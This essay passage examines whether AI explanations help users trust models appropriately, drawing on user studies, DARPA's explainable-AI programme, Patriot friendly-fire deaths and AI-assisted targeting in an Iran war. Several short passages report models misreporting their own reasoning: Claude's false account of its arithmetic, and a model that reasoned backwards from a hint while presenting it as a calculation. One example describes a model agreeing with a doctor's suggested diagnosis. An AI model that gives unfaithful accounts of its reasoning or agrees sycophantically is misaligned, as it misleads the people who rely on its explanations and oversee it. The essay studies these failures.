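This closely matches what Turpin's group found, including the influence of position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation apply general beliefs about why someone might prefer a pair of stockings, such as the knit or the feel, rather than looking inward. People's accounts of what had influenced them often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the experiment. Singh and colleagues made the same comparison for language models and got a similar result.

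People can even defend choices they did not make. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants missed the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. They weren't lying, and neither are patients with certain brain injuries, who give false explanations of their own behaviour with complete conviction, according to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026).

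The evidence from humans is partly encouraging, because people may correctly report what was on their minds even if they can't report how it led to their choice. Something similar may turn out to be true of language models.

It would be unreasonable to reject a model because it cannot perfectly explain its own workings, since no doctor could do so either. But if neither people nor models can reliably explain their choices, it is sensible to put less weight on the explanations of both.

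When enough is at stake, institutions already check people's explanations of their decisions against the decisions themselves. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's accent and sincerely deny it. A bank that takes discrimination seriously will therefore compare the officer's decisions about similar applicants with different accents, rather than rely on the officer's word. With a model, the bank can simply rerun the same application with that detail changed.

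A human adviser's mistakes are also easier to anticipate than a language model's. A doctor knows that a tired colleague may settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind, because they have done it themselves. A language model may choose a diagnosis because it was listed as option B, and few doctors would think to check for that.

### Arguments that anyone can check

Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but the steps it described prove that the answer is 95. Six and nine make 15, and adding the carried one to three and five gives nine tens. Anyone who doubts the answer can check it by following these steps, without knowing what happened inside the network.

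The account does not accurately describe the process, but it does justify the answer, and for many purposes people need only the justification. The steps for the triangle establish that its perimeter is 30 cm whether the model used them, remembered the answer from a textbook or guessed. If the text wrongly gives the long side as 16 cm, a careful reader will reject the argument even if the final answer is right. This drawback is tolerable because a reader who accepts only valid arguments from true premises will never accept a wrong answer.

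Checking a model's stated calculations also gives some protection against explanations built to fit a hint. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate unaided, and a hint that the answer was 4. Barez and colleagues describe how the model worked backwards from the 4, chose a cosine of 0.8 because that would produce it, and presented this as a calculation. Showing that the model had reasoned backwards required an attribution graph, but a reader could check the cosine with a calculator.

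Young mentions a method, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into computer code or logical rules, and an ordinary program runs them to get the answer. At the bank, a model might turn the lending policy into IF-THEN rules and the applicant's letter into a list of facts. The officer would get a rule trace like MYCIN's, and it would be faithful because the rules would have produced the refusal. An opaque network would still do the translation, but if it recorded a missed payment that the letter did not mention, the officer could find the mistake by comparing the list with the letter. Young notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code or rules.

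Documents can serve the same purpose as proofs. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The graph suggested that the model had recognised his name, and that this had suppressed its usual tendency to admit ignorance. A user could find the error without knowing any of that, because the authors' names are on the paper's first page. Similarly, a doctor can look up the guideline that a model cites for a dose. In this respect, a language model with references can offer its users more than MYCIN, the best-known expert system, which could not cite a source for its rule about tetracycline.

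A doctor who finds the guideline passage that a model cited knows only that the passage exists. The model may have overlooked a newer guideline that contradicts it. Such omissions are a serious problem wherever a decision requires weighing evidence. A complete proof with a wrong conclusion must contain a wrong step or a false premise, but an argument for a diagnosis can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a doctor mentions that a patient probably has pneumonia, and the model agrees, citing the fever, the cough and a shadow on the X-ray. The doctor can confirm all three, but the model may have left out a swollen leg that pointed to a blood clot in the lung, and it may have agreed only because the doctor suggested pneumonia.

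Checking the model's answer, however carefully, would not reveal this. The doctor would learn more by starting a new conversation, describing the same patient without suggesting a diagnosis, and seeing whether the model still diagnoses pneumonia.

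## Appropriate trust: what explanations do to users' decisions

Few users would describe a patient again in a new conversation. Most read the answer, perhaps glance at the reasons, and decide. Premise 4 of the criticism depends on how reasons affect that decision. Refusing to trust a system because it can't give reasons is good practical advice only if reasons would help people tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Researchers have tested whether reasons help in this way since the 1990s, with mostly disappointing results.

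### Why more trust is not better trust

Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose four loan officers each decide the same 100 applications, with advice from a program that is right about 80 of them. They can only grant or refuse a loan, so rejecting the program's advice is correct exactly when the advice is wrong.

| Officer | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
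|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no explanations | 64 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| Sees persuasive explanations | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 76 |
| Sees informative explanations | 72 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 88 |
| Follows all advice | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

With persuasive explanations, an officer follows the program 88 times instead of 72 but still makes 76 correct decisions, because the officer accepts eight more correct recommendations and eight more wrong ones. With informative explanations, the officer follows the program 76 times and makes 88 correct decisions. A researcher who counted only how often people took the advice would prefer the persuasive explanations.

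The officer who follows everything does better than two of the others, who reject more right advice than wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that announced events needing a response but missed a few. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the missed events, compared with 59 per cent for students with it. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong instructions when reliable instruments in front of them showed the opposite. The aid gave no reasons, so it was reasonable to hope that explanations would reduce the bias.

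### What auditors accepted from an expert system

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate an expert system's output in a laboratory. Ye and Johnson compared rule traces, justifications and accounts of the system's general strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

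This agrees with Clancey and Swartout, who thought that rule traces left out what users most needed. But Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, not correct decisions. Their method could have detected the rise from 72 to 88 in the table, but not whether the additional advice users accepted was right. This is partly excusable because, as they point out, nobody in auditing can readily verify whether a judgement is correct. But persuasive explanations are also most dangerous in such a field, because a mistaken auditor may never discover the error.

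### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Later experimenters used tasks with known answers, and many reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in the studies they reviewed where the comparison was possible, the AI would have done better without the person. Anything that made people follow the AI's advice more often would therefore have improved their results. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

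Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and paid a bonus that nobody could earn by simply copying the AI. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the reasoning questions.

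On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. The other tasks showed the same pattern, and explanations that one of the researchers wrote by hand worked no better than automatic ones.

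The averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided, and so learned to rely on it less. If so, people's existing knowledge of reviews protected them from the AI's mistakes, rather than the explanations.

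These explanations may have been poor or unfaithful, so a critic of neural networks could reply that a readable model would do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested such a model. In the study, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that added up weighted facts about each apartment. The formula used either two facts or eight, and participants saw either the whole formula or only the price it produced.

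People who saw the two-fact formula understood it, since they were the best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in it than others did in the hidden eight-fact formula, although both groups stayed equally close to the prices they were given. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out how they will use it.

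The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its price by $700,000. The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation, and anyone reading it could see why the price was too high. Yet people who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who saw only the result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the participants had too much to read and overlooked the odd layout. When a note on the screen pointed it out, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments.

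That experiment used a standard measure called weight of advice, which compares how far people move towards the advice with how far they could have moved:

```
weight of advice = |final estimate - first estimate| / |advice - first estimate|
```

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The measure separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. The weight of advice was about the same for the readable formula that used two facts and the hidden one that used eight.

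### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom study individual explanations because doing so is tiring. They thought people instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which improves merely because explanations are present. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

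Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Meals | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

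When the AI was wrong, people who saw explained advice immediately did far worse than people with no AI. Making them think first recovered just under half of the loss, but it hardly changed the overall result because they also rejected more good advice. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67 per cent if they had to think first.

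That trade-off could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. But people trusted and liked the system less in the conditions where they best resisted its mistakes. A hospital that chose software by asking doctors which version they preferred could easily choose the one that misled them most. The benefits were also greater for people who enjoy hard thinking, which a clinic can't expect of all its staff at the end of a long shift.

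The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars, so specialists might do better. A broader 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, gives only limited support for that hope. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with the better of the two, the pairs tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating things such as text. They outperformed both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

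A hospital whose system is more accurate than its doctors can therefore lose accuracy by having them check the system's outputs, even when those outputs come with explanations. The hospital may still have good reasons to keep the doctors' review, such as legal responsibility or unusual patients whom no experiment included.

### Explanations written by language models

Users can easily ignore highlighted phrases and weights. Language models write explanations that resemble a colleague's, which could make those explanations more useful or just more persuasive.

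In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, people generally overestimated how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, people were better at judging which answers to believe. Stating the model's uncertainty may therefore help users more than giving further reasons, as long as the model's probabilities are reliable.

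In an experiment with 308 people the same year, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Bansal and colleagues had found much the same with simpler systems. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers could check sources and notice contradictions without knowing anything about the model.

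Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 study, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six pieces of advice. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. No group saw the advice without reasons, so the study is evidence of automation bias among doctors but not evidence that the reasons made it worse.

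People can also fail to use good advice. A 2026 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the same descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, and a group that used search engines or other methods of their choice did no worse. The model mentioned a relevant condition in most of the conversations, but users often left it out of their answer, even though they were free to ask the model for its reasons. Part of the problem was that users described the case incompletely, which an explanation of the model's answer would not have fixed.

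### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, an AI proposed the exit to a maze, and some participants also saw its proposed route marked on the maze. In large mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong proposals, because checking whether a marked route crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. In small mazes the marked route made little difference, because solving the maze was as easy as checking the route.

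Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld concluded more generally from the earlier experiments that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Highlighting the word "delicious" in a beer review does not do this, because the reviewer may go on to complain about everything else, and the user has to read the whole review to find out.

Whether a user should check a system's output also depends on how long the check takes. Suppose that a system's diagnoses are wrong in one case out of ten, that each wrong diagnosis later creates an hour of extra work for the doctor, and that a check would catch every mistake. Checking then prevents an average of 6 minutes of extra work per case. A doctor who needs 10 minutes to check a diagnosis loses time by checking, but an explanation that cuts the check to 2 minutes makes it worthwhile.

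If the system improves and is wrong only once in 100 cases, checking saves an average of 36 seconds per case, so even the 2-minute check takes more time than it saves. Doctors may therefore check a better system less, which is reasonable if only their own time counts. But the calculation leaves out the patient, who suffers most of the harm from a wrong diagnosis, so a hospital may have to require checks that its doctors would otherwise skip.

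Some outputs cannot be checked quickly, even with an explanation. When a network detects a truck in an hour of video, an explanation can mark the time and the part of the picture for an analyst to check. But no highlighted patch can confirm that the video contains no truck, so the analyst must watch the whole hour. Predictions are even harder to check. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant missed a payment, but not that the applicant will miss another. An explanation can reveal that such a prediction relied on false information, but it doesn't make the prediction itself easier to check.

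### What DARPA set out to build

The largest organised attempt to make explanations useful came from DARPA, the US military research agency that had helped pay for MYCIN's explanations forty years earlier. According to XAITK, the website for the programme's software, DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. David Gunning, its first manager, had been a vice president of Cycorp, the company that developed Lenat's Cyc.

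In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) gave prospective bidders six questions that a user should be able to ask a system. Two of them, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", were about a single output. Two others, about when the system succeeds and when it fails, required knowledge of its general behaviour. The remaining two were about when to trust the system and how to correct an error. MYCIN could answer "Why did you do that?" well, but it could not tell a doctor when it was likely to fail.

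The briefing also contained a chart that compared learning methods by accuracy and explainability. It showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. DARPA wanted methods that would improve on this trade-off in both respects. The chart was labeled "notional", meaning it was not based on measurements, and Cynthia Rudin later reprinted it as a fictional depiction of the trade-off.

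The programme itself produced a small piece of evidence that work on explanation need not reduce accuracy. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, who took over as the programme's manager, describes how a team at Berkeley used a technique originally meant for explanation to check whether an image network was relying on the right evidence. This raised the network's accuracy at identifying aircraft types from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, though it did not make the network readable.

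*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes three approaches that DARPA pursued: changing neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, building readable models instead, and inferring a simpler model from an opaque one, as LIME does. In some versions of the first approach, a second network learned to write the explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) gives an example in which a picture is labelled as a downy woodpecker, and the explanation cites the bird's black and white feathers and the red spot on its crown. A birdwatcher can check that the picture shows these features, even if the first network recognised the bird some other way.

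### Analysts, drone operators and psychologists

One of the programme's two problem areas was data analytics, in which an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from a system that searches large collections of video, images and text. Such systems raise many false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which findings to report and which to pursue. In DARPA's example, the system reports that a video shows two trucks being loaded.

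In autonomy, an operator sends a drone or other vehicle on a series of missions. The system explains its behaviour in an after-action review like the one in Full Spectrum Command, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next. Unlike the analyst, who must judge one finding now, the operator must learn where the machine is generally competent.

Eleven teams built systems, at an expected cost of roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It included William Clancey, who had examined the gaps in MYCIN's rules. DARPA wanted this team to summarise what psychologists knew and turn it into a computational model that could predict which explanations would work.

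According to the psychologists, an explanation changes the user's mental model, meaning the user's idea of how the system works and where it fails. A better mental model lets the user perform better, and initial trust or mistrust becomes appropriate trust. The experiments with apartment prices suggest that a better mental model does not always improve performance, because people who understood the short formula were no better at correcting its mistake.

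In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, their review for the programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) urged researchers to measure how well the person and the machine perform together, not just separately. They also favoured tasks in which users explore a system, for example by looking for its bugs, over tasks in which users are passively given an explanation. In 2025, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI reported any tests with people, and complained that the field does not take such tests seriously enough.

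DARPA insisted on tests with people. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, and its plan compared four conditions: the new system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The comparison between the first two matters most because it separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of a better or worse model.

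According to Gunning and Aha, the evaluators measured the quality of the explanation, the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model, performance on the task, and appropriate trust. The original plan also listed the ability to find and correct the system's errors, but only as "extra credit". Gorry, who had asked for explanations in 1972, wanted them mainly for correcting errors.

### What DARPA learned

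By July 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies, most of them online and without supervision. Turek lists the main results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong.

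The last finding is hard to reconcile with those of Bansal and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants often followed wrong advice because it came with an explanation. Turek's summary gives no figures that would resolve the conflict. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. Users can see the error immediately when an explanation points to the wrong part of a picture, but not when it lists plausible carbohydrate values for the wrong ingredient.

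Some of the successes were in helping users understand a system rather than helping them trust it appropriately. In one study, a program explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar X-rays from its training data. Radiologists could then predict the program's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. This is useful to someone testing the program, but a radiologist diagnosing a patient already has the program's answer and wants to know whether it is correct.

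The drone project had less encouraging results. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes a system that marked risks on a map to help users interpret flight plans. Explanations shown after users had made a decision had only a small effect on their ability to work out for themselves which drone was better for a mission. The researchers concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision, when person and machine could solve the problem together. They reached this conclusion by reflecting on the study afterwards, so it still needs to be tested. It also conflicts with DARPA's plan for autonomy, in which operators were supposed to learn from explanations after a mission.

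In 2021 Gunning and Turek published a retrospective with Eric Vorm and Jennifer Wang. The successes they listed were new techniques, a public software toolkit and better methods for testing explanations on people. The psychologists had produced descriptive models of explanation that helped in designing the tests, but the computational model proved too ambitious. Without it, a developer can't calculate in advance whether an explanation will help and has to try it on users. Gunning, Turek and their coauthors also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, because developers, operators and regulators need different things. Systems that automatically adapt their explanations to each group were, in their view, still a long way off.

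Despite these results, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a Defense Department summary, repeated the claim behind the programme that explainable AI was essential if future "warfighters" were to understand and appropriately trust their machines. The teams working on autonomy had tested their systems mainly in driving and flight simulators and in games such as StarCraft II, where operators could start again after trusting a wrong output.

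## Trust in AI for targeting and command

Critics of neural networks often use examples from war because a missile crew or commander who trusts a wrong output may kill people they never meant to attack, whereas someone who makes the same mistake in StarCraft II loses a game.

Trust is also harder to get right in war than in a clinic. A crew may have less than a minute to decide. The enemy also tries to deceive. If a network recognises missile launchers by their outline and heat, the enemy can build decoys that match both, and a perfectly faithful explanation will then describe a fake launcher. People also seldom learn whether they were right. A hospital soon finds out which of its pneumonia patients died, but a commander who destroys a building may never learn who was inside. The commander is also legally accountable for the attack.

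### What the law requires of a commander

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian buildings from military objectives. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

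These duties apply to each target. A commander cannot learn from a good test record which buildings on a list are wrong, just as a doctor cannot learn from one which patients a system has misjudged. The commander needs a justification for thinking that a particular building is in military use, such as a recent photograph of soldiers unloading ammunition there. The law does not require an account of how the software reached its output, though such an account may lead the commander to the photograph.

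Other duties concern a weapon as a whole. Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances, and the Protocol bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. States can largely answer these questions by testing the weapon, without explaining any single output.

The word "feasible" connects the two kinds of duty, since what is feasible depends on the time available. A crew that appears to have one minute before a missile hits can do little more than rely on tested equipment, but a staff planning to bomb a building next week has time to look for the photograph.

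Commanders are also criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime, but whether a mistake is honest depends partly on what the commander knew about the software's test results. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 per cent. A commander who knew those figures and attacked a supposed tank in a snowstorm based only on the software's identification could hardly claim that a misidentification was unexpected.

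### The Patriot deaths of 2003

People can also place too much trust in a machine that has no neural network. The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find and classify aircraft and missiles, and fires missiles to intercept them. In 2003 it classified them by criteria that people had programmed. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot before Patriot can fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

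Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board of inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded identification request and got no reply. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both people in the Tornado.

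The board found many contributory causes. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had also trained the battery's crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

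FlightGlobal adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 radar tracks at the time and the battery had intercepted an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the plane's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was heading towards it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the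 command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check before the system fired. Electromagnetic interference with the radar then caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found nothing, and homed in on the F/A-18. Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Those statements are compatible, since a command can reject a board's recommendation, but the two accounts of the launch order are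 hard to reconcile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements of friendly planes amounted to about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of all 11 engagements. A crew looking at a symbol needs the second figure, which depends on how many friends and enemies are in the sky. If there had been 900 engagements of enemy missiles, the same two mistakes would have been only about 0.2 per cent of the total. The Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

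### Whether reasons could have saved the crews

Patriot could in principle have produced a rule trace like MYCIN's, because people had written its criteria. For the Tornado, the trace might have stated, accurately, that the object was descending towards the battery on a missile's flight profile and had not answered the identification signal. A crew with orders to trust the system would probably have taken the trace as confirmation that the object was a missile, since a real missile would have met the same conditions.

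A counterfactual explanation of the kind Debrief gave would have been more useful. The board concluded that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the classification, so the display could have warned that the object would have counted as friendly if it had replied. The crew could have read that in a few seconds, and if they had known how often identification failed, they could have seen how weak the evidence was. The Army knew about this problem from earlier exercises and tests, in which Patriot positively identified too few aircraft, according to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Even with such a warning, the crew would have had to choose between firing and waiting for what might be a real missile. They could have made that choice better if they had practised with false alarms, which their training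 had neglected.

An explanation would have been most useful before the war, when an engineer could have compared the criteria with a list of Iraq's missiles, seen that the criteria were too broad, and narrowed them for every battery at once.

Reasons for the classification would have helped even less in the F/A-18's case. According to Central Command, the operators had reasons, but they treated two reports of the same mistake as separate evidence. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 100 cases. Both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if whatever fools one battery always fools the other, in which case the second report adds nothing. An explanation could have helped only by showing that the two reports might share a cause.

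By Hawley's account, the officer needed to know what Patriot would do next. A warning that any launcher would fire as soon as it was ready might well have saved White's life, even if it didn't explain the classification.

Hawley reports that Army trainees now learn to question the system to confirm or reject its classifications. However, Hawley considers their training still too short, and similar incidents have occurred in later tests when events did not go as planned. Distrust also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission.

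Hawley thinks that in both cases the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If so, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who approved the criteria and the training. But investigators sometimes fault the person who gives the order. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two US Navy F/A-18s, fired at them and hit one. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also that action at several levels could have prevented it.

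### Maven in the war with Iran

Patriot crews react to incoming objects, whereas people who use the Maven Smart System mostly choose what to attack. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that the project began in 2017, when analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. The software company Palantir built the present system.

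*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what an operator sees. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box. The operator selects one, compares the distance, fuel and time to strike of the weapons available nearby, and can order the attack on the same screen and then watch its effects.

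The yellow box explains very little. The operator can use it to check that the picture contains a truck, but not to learn why the network classified it as one. The picture also can't always show who is driving the truck or what people are doing inside a building.

Language models are a newer addition. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign that the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that Maven, which had Anthropic's Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one part of the system. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer also swore in a June court filing that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows that the military used to deploy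 "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Contributing to a workflow could mean picking targets or only tidying up reports. If the models also wrote reasons for their suggestions, those reasons could have misdescribed how the models produced them, as Claude did when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

The public knows much more about Maven's speed than about how anyone checks its output. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks, and with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". Stanley's statement gives no error rate and does not describe how staff review a suggested target. Stanley considers it settled that the technology works and now asks how to expand it from 50,000 users to more than three million.

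*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more review time than that, because staff may have prepared many of them long before the war and many people work at once. Fifty reviewers on duty around the clock could have given each target 72 minutes of one person's time, and five could have given it about seven. Outsiders can't tell whether the review was serious without knowing how many reviewers there were and what they looked at.

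The members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon are not much better informed, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, though one of them, Republican Rob Wittman, was confident that a human was in the loop. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI supports, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up with the systems, even though the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do.

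There is also little public evidence that the technology protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the United States began using AI there, but that alone does not show that AI caused the rise.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the deaths at more than 170, most of them children, while a UN mission reported 157. The building had once been part of a military base, and according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, US intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school.

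AI's role in the Minab school strike remains unclear. The Arms Control Association's article describes the school as having been on an AI-generated target list that people did not supervise adequately, but it also calls AI's role unclear. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but this is only his opinion. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. The UN mission saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

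Some of these claims are compatible. Somebody may have failed to update a map, Maven may have used it, and somebody else may have approved the result. In that case, a network that worked perfectly would still have suggested the school, as would an expert system or a human analyst using the same map. Marking schools as places not to strike would not have helped either, because the map did not record this building as a school.

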